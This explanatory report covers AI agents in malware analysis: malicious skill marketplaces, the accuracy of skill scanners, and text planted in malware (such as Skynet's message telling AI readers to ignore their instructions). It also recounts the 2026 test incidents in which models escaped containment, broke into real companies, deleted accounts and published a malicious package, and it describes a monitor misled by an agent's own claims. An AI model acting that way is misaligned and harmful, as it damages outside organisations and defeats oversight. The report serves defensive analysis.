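Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely, even for ClawHub in the same few weeks. Koi's first audit found 12%, and Unit 42 cites an estimate of about 17% by the security company Bitdefender. But a technical report by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk found only 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. This figure is a minimum, because the researchers counted only skills they had confirmed by hand and didn't have time to review everything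 their scanner flagged. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, also found 1.9%, classifying 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills as likely malicious.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much lower share of malicious skills elsewhere. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills on GitHub. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates, which they ran in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

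That is 0.16% of the collection. The researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills, and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so they probably missed some malware. They also collected their data from sites other than ClawHub, in the month the ClawHub campaign was beginning.

For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills to test scanners. They started with public reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from version histories. Two researchers checked each skill. The search produced 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. This count can't be used to estimate the share of ClawHub skills that are malicious, because the researchers looked specifically for malicious ones.

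| Count | Where the skills came from | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Koi, 1 February | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | ClawHub | 824 of over 10,700 | Under 8% |
| Antiy, 5 February | ClawHub, including removed skills | At least 1,184 | – |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | 49 of 2,556 (likely) | 1.9% |
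| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Guo and colleagues | ClawHub, malicious skills only | 703 | – |

A few uploaders account for most of these skills. Two accounts published 81% of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected, and one attacker was behind 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The share of malicious skills on a marketplace can therefore rise or fall by several percentage points because one person runs an upload script or a moderator deletes one account. This share is also a poor measure of how likely a user is to install a malicious skill, which depends on what people download.

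### Malicious and merely insecure

Some widely quoted figures are much higher because they count skills with security issues or vulnerabilities instead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills and some kind of issue in 36.8%. Li, Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%.

Unlike a malicious skill, whose author intends harm, an insecure skill may come from an honest author who left a password in a file or told the agent to print one on the screen. Nearly 18% of the ClawHub skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned fetch content from outside sources such as web pages. This is often the purpose of the skill, but a stranger who can edit one of those pages may be able to influence the agent.

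A team that finds a malicious skill should remove it and replace every password the agent could reach, while an insecure skill may need only a repair or tighter permissions. Even the 13.4% includes skills that the scanner flagged and nobody confirmed, so it is not a count of malicious skills.

Skills for security work are especially easy to misjudge. A legitimate malware-analysis skill may describe how malware steals passwords and include commands for taking hostile files apart. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill that teaches an agent to steal Windows credentials and has a note restricting it to authorised use. The contents of such a skill, like those of a remote-control program, may not show whether a professional tester or a criminal is using it.

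### How well scanners find malicious skills

Guo and colleagues tested skill scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Most of the malicious skills were artificial. A language model wrote them to cover 108 combinations of behaviour and method, and the researchers kept the 3,214 that passed a test in a sandbox. The rest were the 703 real skills and 27 samples from scanners' own test suites. The table shows five of the 12 scanner configurations they compared:

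| Scanner | Precision | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, real ones only | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 80.5% | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6% | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2% | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

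Guo and colleagues don't give Sentry's overall recall on real skills, but their results for individual types of attack imply at least 92%.

The first three scanners use language models to read a skill's instructions together with its code. They catch most malicious skills but flag many legitimate ones that install programs or ask for passwords. The other two mainly look for explicit signs of malware, so they raise few false alarms but miss attacks written as ordinary-looking instructions.

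VirusTotal's recall is four times as high on real skills as on the full set. About 87% of the real skills deliver malware in the way the ClawHub campaign did, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Neither overall recall figure predicts how it would do against the next campaign, because the real skills mostly show what two accounts did in early 2026, while the artificial ones cover many types of attack about equally, regardless of how common each type is in practice.

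VirusTotal's tiny false positive rate is also an underestimate. Guo and colleagues took their benign skills from the most downloaded on ClawHub, which had all passed the marketplace's screening. VirusTotal was part of that screening, so the sample already excluded most of the skills that VirusTotal would have wrongly flagged.

The precision figures assume that half of all skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues studied a collection with 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If Sentry's scanner had the same error rates on a collection like that, it would catch about 154 of the malicious skills but also flag about 23,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged skills would be malicious.

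Content manipulation, making an agent put false or biased material in its output, may be the most worrying category for a security team. For example, a skill could tell an agent to report a certain malware family as harmless. AI-Infra-Guard caught 36% of the skills in this category and Cisco's scanner caught 32%, while Sentry's caught more than 91%. Only one of the 703 real skills was of this kind, so the threat is mostly hypothetical so far.

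A clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that in late November, skills.sh still listed a malicious skill that three independent audits had marked "PASS".

### Checking the surrounding repository

A scanner usually examines a skill on its own, but many skills belong to larger software projects. A skill that asks for a cloud password looks less suspicious in a project for managing cloud servers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this context could reduce false alarms.

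They first compared scanners on a collection of 238,180 skills. Between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed, depending on the scanner and marketplace. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and 8,402 were flagged by at least one. Nearly three-quarters of those were flagged by just one scanner, much as Koc and colleagues found on ClawHub, and only 33 were flagged by all five.

The researchers then examined 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, along with their GitHub repositories. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and up to three of its files. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about one cent per skill, cheap enough for a marketplace to repeat regularly.

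This probably removes many false alarms, but the evidence that the other 2,872 skills are harmless is thin. Two reviewers checked a random sample of 20 repositories, of which 18 were still available, and judged all 18 benign. That result is compatible with as many as 15% of the flagged repositories being malicious. The researchers also didn't test the method on known malicious skills, so its recall is unknown. An attacker could try to evade it by writing a whole project to match a malicious skill. The researchers could not have used the method on the ClawHub campaign, because ClawHub hosts skills itself, so there were no repositories to compare the skills with.

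### Fake security tools

Some malicious skills have posed as security tools. In its update of 16 February, Koi lists "fake security-scanning skills" among the new categories it found on ClawHub, but it doesn't name them or say how many it found. Neither Koi nor Antiy identifies a malicious skill that posed as a malware-analysis tool, and the categories they describe in detail are aimed at other users, such as cryptocurrency traders and office workers.

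Koi had just published a real security scanner on ClawHub, a skill called Clawdex that checks other skills against its list of malicious ones. Users looking for protection after the campaign could therefore find both real and fake scanners there.

Repository checks may be least useful against malicious projects disguised as security tools. Holzbauer and colleagues did not count a suspicious repository among their 15 remaining cases if it was categorised as a security tool. This avoids accusing honest researchers whose projects contain attack code, but it would also clear a malicious project whose disguise succeeded.

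A malware analyst is better placed than most users to check a skill before installing it. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 56% of ClawHub skills, and more than 84% of those from the other sources, contain no scripts, so the analyst often has only text to read. If a skill includes scripts or tells the agent to download something, the analyst can examine those files in an isolated lab like any other suspicious file.

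## Containing the agent: hostile files and the 2026 test incidents

Malware analysts work in isolated laboratories so that the programs they examine can't harm other computers. An AI agent adds two risks: text inside a file can mislead the agent, and the agent can act on systems outside the laboratory. Malware authors have planted such text since at least 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

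### Text planted in malware

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a message in Skynet's code that told any AI model reading it to abandon its instructions and report no malware. When Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the message and continued the analysis.

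This is only mildly reassuring, because Check Point Research tried one clumsy message on two models. The program also looks like an unfinished experiment, since it prints the data it collects on the screen instead of sending it to an attacker. Check Point expects more and better attempts, because after defenders began using sandboxes, malware authors developed hundreds of ways to evade them.

Five months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed a similar case, FRUITSHELL, which Google has observed in real operations. The program gives an intruder remote control of a computer and contains prompts meant to get past security systems that use language models. Google doesn't report whether the prompts worked. Because anyone can download FRUITSHELL, some intruders who use it may not know that the prompts are there.

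Text in a file can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. The LOTUSLITE sample that Project Ire analysed contains the name of the hacking group Mustang Panda. Microsoft suggests the name could be a leftover from development, a boast or a deliberate plant. Acronis had linked the malware family to the same group through other evidence, but only with moderate confidence. A model that treated the name as confirmation could therefore turn a cautious attribution into a confident one because of text the malware's author wrote.

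Ire did not attribute the file to anyone, which was the right outcome. This is weak evidence that it can resist misleading text, because its task is to decide whether a file is malicious, not who wrote it. The name also pointed towards the correct verdict, so a malicious file whose text made it look harmless would be a harder test. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIBI* that misleading content in malicious files could make some leading models call them benign, and that a more cautious prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

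A hostile file can lead the agent to a wrong verdict, which seems to have been the aim of both Skynet and FRUITSHELL. If the agent can run commands, text planted in the file might also make it delete evidence or send a victim's data to an attacker. Isolating the agent limits the damage from such commands, but it can't prevent a wrong verdict, because an ordinary report carries the verdict outside the laboratory.

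### Four exercises that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic found a fourth in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

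*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers all four incidents. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, with each flag hidden on a fictional organisation's computer. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs such tests to measure how well it can attack computer systems. The company switches off the safeguards that would normally block such work, so the test depends on a sealed environment.

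According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't abort the task | Took control of an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
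| Claude Opus 4.7 | It failed to find the hidden text, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It decided to reach its target through a public software package | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
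| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the repository from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour. The 15 systems that installed it probably all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware.

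By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it knew about. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Why Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they seemed to believe it. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped after realising that its target was real.

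By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5, which could evidently tell real systems from simulated ones when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the output from the incident, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in its written reasoning only 1% of the time, and dismissed most of the rest as part of the simulation.

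Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger signs of a real system raised that share to about 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. It abandoned its original route only when the output stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

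These results make it hard to blame the incident entirely on the false prompt. If the model had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have become more careful as that belief weakened.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable. In replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

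The internal research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in other replays, but the fact that it stopped in the original run was at least partly luck.

Anthropic is least concerned about the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to abandon the task eight times but couldn't because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. But when it carried on, its reasoning contained no doubts about whether it was authorised to attack the systems it found.

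Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases. But a model can be misaligned without hiding its actions, and these models openly recorded breaking into other people's systems with little regard for the consequences.

The finding also doesn't mean that Mythos 5 was fully candid. When Anthropic paused the run and asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers, compared with 27% when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read. Tests of the model's internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it hadn't expressed, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

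Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, and other models graded many of the results. Anthropic has given METR broad access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic's own conclusions are at least less favourable to the company than those it published in July.

### When a model persuades its monitor

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have detected the incidents. A monitor that reviews records afterward flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor is a language model, and it accepted Mythos 5's statements that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed those statements and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

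The monitor based its judgement on text from the agent it was supposed to assess, which is much the same weakness that hostile files exploit. Mythos 5 apparently wasn't trying to fool the monitor, but the effect was similar. A security team that uses one agent to check another should therefore have the checking agent examine what the first agent did before reading its explanation.

Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these tests. The company built them after the incidents, so the results don't show how well they would detect a different kind of failure.

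### Other laboratories and the regulators

Meta and Google had similar incidents. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular also ran this test, and that a fictional company in it had the same name as a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

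Google had known about the incidents since late July but felt it didn't have to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs at that time and had since fixed every known problem.

Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same testing company, Irregular, whose environments had the same security problem, so their incidents are not three independent failures of containment. The number of incidents is therefore weak evidence of how often laboratories leave test environments open. It is better evidence about the models, because models from three developers attacked real systems when they could reach them.

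Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Meta's and Anthropic's models used connections that someone had left open. Correct settings would have contained Meta's and Anthropic's models, but the flaw that OpenAI's agent exploited was in the barrier itself.

In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so the model did not have to break through a barrier to get online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

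Lawmakers and regulators have begun to respond. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta calling for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. It also called misconfigured test environments unacceptable given the stakes. A disclosure rule would have mattered in Google's case, because the public learned of the incidents almost two months after the company did.

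The European Union may be able to use an existing law. The European Commission's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

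Formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to a 6 December report (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

### What a malware laboratory can do about it

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. A malware laboratory falls between ordinary use and the tests. Its agent isn't supposed to attack other systems, but it may be told that its environment is isolated, and it handles files full of real internet addresses. It can also get an impossible task, such as recovering the next stage of malware from a server that no longer exists.

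Zeltser's advice on setting up a laboratory covers both hostile files and agents that go too far. The table shows how his main precautions, and a second method of analysis, apply to each problem:

| Precaution | A file causes a wrong verdict | A file makes the agent misuse its tools | The agent enters outside systems on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated laboratory | No help | Limits the damage | Prevents it if the isolation holds |
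| Few permitted connections | No help | Limits where data can go | Helps unless the task needs the internet |
| Disposable machines | No help | Repair the laboratory only | No help |
| Human approval | No help | Stops the actions it covers | Stops the actions it covers |
| Time limit | No help | Little help | Limits how far the agent gets |
| Second method of analysis | Often reveals the error | No help | No help |

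Zeltser recommends running the agent inside the isolated laboratory, because a sample may contain text meant to hijack the agent. On the analyst's everyday computer, the agent might have access to email, saved passwords and the company's network. Inside the laboratory, it should have access to little worth stealing apart from the samples.

The 2026 incidents show why a team shouldn't assume that its laboratory is sealed. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. A malware team could check its own isolation fairly easily by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine before each session. This would reveal an open connection like Irregular's, but not an unknown flaw like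 the one OpenAI's models exploited.

An agent that uses a commercial model can't be completely isolated, because it has to contact the model's provider. Zeltser advises allowing only the connections the agent needs. This would stop a hijacked agent from sending a file directly to an attacker's server, but the agent could still include confidential text in what it sends to the provider. Every additional service the agent can use is another possible way for data to leave.

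Agents can also influence each other through services they are permitted to use. Fortune reports that the OpenAI models used an internal message board to help each other before they entered Hugging Face. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that personal agents in separate sandboxes could pass harmful instructions along through email or shared documents, much as a computer worm spreads. A security team's shared folder of case notes could spread instructions in the same way if one agent copied planted text into it.

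Zeltser recommends saving a snapshot of each system in its clean state so that the analyst can restore it after a session. Restoring the snapshots removes malware and any changes a manipulated agent made to the laboratory. But it can't retrieve data that has already left the laboratory, and it wouldn't have helped the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package. If the analyst copies the agent's notes to a restored machine, any misleading text in them is copied too.

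Zeltser also wants the agent to get approval before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs the sample. This is probably the best protection against an incident like the one with Mythos 5, because a person would have had good reason to refuse a request to publish malware on a public site. Approval works best if limited to a few important actions. The Mythos 5 run had about 1,900 actions, and anyone who had to approve them all would probably soon stop reading them.

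Requiring human approval doesn't protect against a wrong verdict, because the agent doesn't ask permission to give one. Approval may even make the consequences worse, because an analyst who has just read that a file is harmless is more likely to approve a request to run it.

Zeltser suggests limiting how long an agent can work so that it doesn't repeat a failing approach for hours. Three of Anthropic's four models turned to outside systems after failing to find the answer or losing access to their targets. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, so a time limit might well have ended the run first. Mythos 5 decided within its first 70 actions to publish its package, but it needed about 1,300 more to do so.

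An agent should also be able to give up. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run, this time giving it a command for ending a broken task and promising no penalty for using it. The model always stopped within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A malware team could include this precaution in the agent's instructions with little effort. Anthropic also tells its partners to confirm that a task is solvable before giving it to a model.

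Clear boundaries also help, but their wording matters. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. If the claim of no access is false, the model may take a working connection as evidence that everything it reaches is simulated. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

Even a clear instruction doesn't always keep a model within its limits. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model immediately in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also built simulated exercises that the models could complete only by going beyond the stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These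 rates are probably higher than in normal work, because the automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour and the models correctly believed that the environment was simulated.

None of these restrictions would help an analyst notice that a file had misled the agent into a wrong verdict. To notice this, the analyst needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the file, such as a recording of what the program does in a sandbox. A false description in a file can mislead a model, but it doesn't change the program's behaviour. The analyst still has to check that the program ran.

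## Dual use: who should have these tools

Nobody intended the models in the 2026 test incidents to attack real organisations, but criminals and intelligence services can use the same abilities on purpose. This has led to a dispute over who should have agents that can take software apart. The argument for restricting access has three premises:

1. Reading compiled code helps attackers as well as defenders.
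2. Agents and skills reduce the expertise that an attack requires.
3. Nobody can recall a model or tool once its developer has released it for anyone to copy.

Some argue that developers should keep the most capable agents closed and let only vetted people use them for sensitive security work. Critics reply that attackers already have such tools, that understaffed defenders need the help, and that safeguards also block honest analysts.

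### Finding flaws with a malware analyst's tools

Attackers can use a decompiler on legitimate software to look for flaws that would let them break into the computers running it. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find such flaws in 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

Each agent received one compiled component and no hint about where to look. It had Ghidra, a debugger and isolated virtual machines, a setup much like the laboratory G DATA's analyst built for malware. To get credit for a flaw, the agent had to crash the system and correctly explain the cause. Software repeated every crash on fresh machines, and a language model then checked the explanations and removed duplicates.

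The table shows what seven models found with the same output limit. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run a copy.

| Model | Type | Flaws found | Cost per flaw | Flaws that still crashed Windows nine months later |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | $37 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | $175 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | $165 | 11 |
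| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 19 | $11 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 15 | $165 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 13 | $386 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | $23 | 1 |

The researchers also ran GPT-6 Sol without the decompiler Ghidra, on a smaller budget. It found 23 flaws, compared with an average of 70 with Ghidra. This is direct evidence for the first premise, because the same tool that helps an agent explain malware also accounts for much of its success at finding flaws in legitimate software.

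Including the extra runs with GPT-6 Sol, the agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a September 2026 version of Windows, nine months newer than the one they had examined. Most were not very dangerous. The researchers classified 82 as able only to crash the computer and 43 as leaking information from its memory. The other 21 might let an attacker run code or gain more control, but the agents only had to produce a crash, and turning a crash into a working attack takes more work.

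OpenAI supported the experiments with a grant, and its model GPT-6 Sol both found the most flaws and judged the reports. OpenAI's involvement probably doesn't change the main result, because software confirmed every crash and the researchers corrected only 10 of the model's 334 verdicts in the comparison.

Microsoft could run the same agents and fix the flaws they find. Some evidence suggests that defenders already keep up with the worst flaws. Of the 64 findings in the two most serious categories, only 10 still worked on the September version, and updates had fixed the flaw itself in 48 of the other 54.

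But together, the seven models found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in these components over the nine months. They also tended to find different flaws. Of the 70 distinct flaws from the comparison that remained in September, only 16 were found by more than one model. A defender who has searched with one model therefore can't assume that an attacker using another will find nothing new, and the attacker may need only one flaw.

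### What attackers ask AI models to do

Attackers have tried to use public models in this way. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how a group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in compiled programs, then asked for help finding flaws in devices such as routers. A February report from the same team described how APT31, a group based in China, posed as a security researcher trying out a set of hacking tools and had Gemini analyse weaknesses in specific targets in the United States.

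An honest researcher and an attacker could send the same messages. The model has only the text to go on, so it can't tell whether the sender has permission to test the target.

Attackers have also experimented with skills. Google mentions wooyun-legacy, a public skill for Claude Code that condenses more than 85,000 vulnerability cases from a Chinese bug bounty platform, where companies reward people who report flaws. The examples are meant to help a model examine code as an experienced tester would. Google doesn't report whether the skill improved the attackers' results, and skills don't always help with security tasks.

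The May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. This one bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but the attacker also needed a valid user's credentials. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google worked with the maker to disclose the flaw and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack.

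Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, but the evidence it describes comes mainly from the style of the script, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The tool was also open source, so nobody had to decompile it, and restricting agents that read compiled code might have made no difference in this case.

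### From experiments to intrusions

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) suggests that little of the malware connected with AI reaches a victim. Unit 42 collected 405 samples, searched for them in data from computers protected by its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, and found 12. The rest were mostly researchers' demonstrations, files organisations had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

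The figure of 12 counts samples, not victims, and one of the samples, a fake recipe app, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Eight of the 12 hashes belong to FunkSec, ransomware that a language model probably helped to write, but the figure also includes malware with only a loose connection to AI, such as a file that Unit 42 included only because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed bait. The data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, more than a year before Unit 42 published the study.

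Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, using the same methods that stop conventional malware. But the security company Arctic Wolf found that 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed had no detections by signature-based antivirus software when it collected them. Both results could be right, because signatures recognise known patterns, whereas Palo Alto Networks also runs files in a sandbox and monitors their behaviour. Like Unit 42, Arctic Wolf found that few of these samples appear in known attacks, and it linked only 1.4% to known targeted attacks or threat actors.

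Counting malware samples also misses newer attacks in which an agent carries out the intrusion. The model can run on the attacker's side and send commands to the victim's computers, so the victim may never receive a file that contains any AI. Unit 42 was already worried about agents when it published the study. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reported the company's view that AI now favoured attackers and that organisations were unprepared.

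In early September, Unit 42 described an intrusion in which AI agents carried out every step in less than ten hours. It estimated that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. Cornelißen (2026) checked the account in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* and found that the agents had used only known weaknesses. Unit 42 first called the attack ransomware but corrected this a day later.

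In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described more campaigns, which Unit 42 had tracked. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports more than ten between July and September. In each, the attackers first got in through a vulnerable web application. A person set the goal and made the main decisions, while the agent explored the network, collected passwords and moved on to other computers. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was.

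Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers a campaign that used Cairn, an open-source framework for running AI agents. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that the campaign comprised 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, with unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten. IT Brew describes another campaign, in which the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with agents, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

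Attackers are evidently using agents in real intrusions, and the low count from the August study is weak evidence against this because its data is older and covers something else. It is still unclear how common such intrusions are. Unit 42 can report only the cases it discovers, and its parent company sells protection against them. Agents may also be easier to recognise than people. In every campaign Faisal describes, the agents organised their commands under headings and wrote overly descriptive comments, and in more than half, they left notes explaining their reasoning.

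### How much expertise an attacker still needs

Most of the attackers Google names are state-backed groups that already had experts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on a statement by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to remain limited to states that back such groups. It also thinks wider access to commercial and open-source tools is making attacks easier for criminals and hacktivists.

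One early sign of this is HONESTCUE, a program that uses Gemini to write part of its code while it runs. Google suspects that one person or a small group with limited skills developed it. The program still seemed experimental when Google found it, so it is an example of a less skilled developer trying something new, not of a successful attack.

Agents may reduce the need for expertise more in attack than in defence. It takes experience to notice that an agent has misjudged a file, but it is usually obvious whether an attempt to take over a computer has worked. In one campaign that Faisal describes, an agent tried five ways of gaining more control over a system, moving on whenever one failed. A beginner using such an agent wouldn't need to know why the earlier attempts had failed.

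This advantage is limited because failed attempts can trigger alerts, and the people in these campaigns still provided the initial access and chose the targets. But the second premise seems at least partly right, and agents probably most help people who know what they want to attack but not how to carry out every step.

### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the security industry exaggerates what AI has changed. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he argues that attackers have automated their work for decades. In 1988, the Morris Worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day, and in 2003 the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds.

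Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins also writes that most criminals aren't interested in new technology for its own sake and prefer to buy a finished service that works. He thinks publicity distorts people's impressions, because every attack that involves AI makes the news while ordinary phishing doesn't. His example is PromptLock, which news sites called the first AI-powered ransomware but was actually a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. He thinks the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are not particularly new and don't require AI.

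The comparison with worms is only partly fair. A worm like SQL Slammer repeats one method, so fixing one flaw protects a computer from it, but an agent can look for another way in. Hutchins also wrote before Unit 42's November reports, though a few dozen operations don't contradict his claim that most attackers had not yet adopted generative AI.

His conclusion about defence fits the evidence well. The agents in the ten-hour intrusion used only known weaknesses, and the campaigns from July to September began with vulnerable web applications. An organisation that had fixed these weaknesses would have been much harder to break into, however quickly the agent worked.

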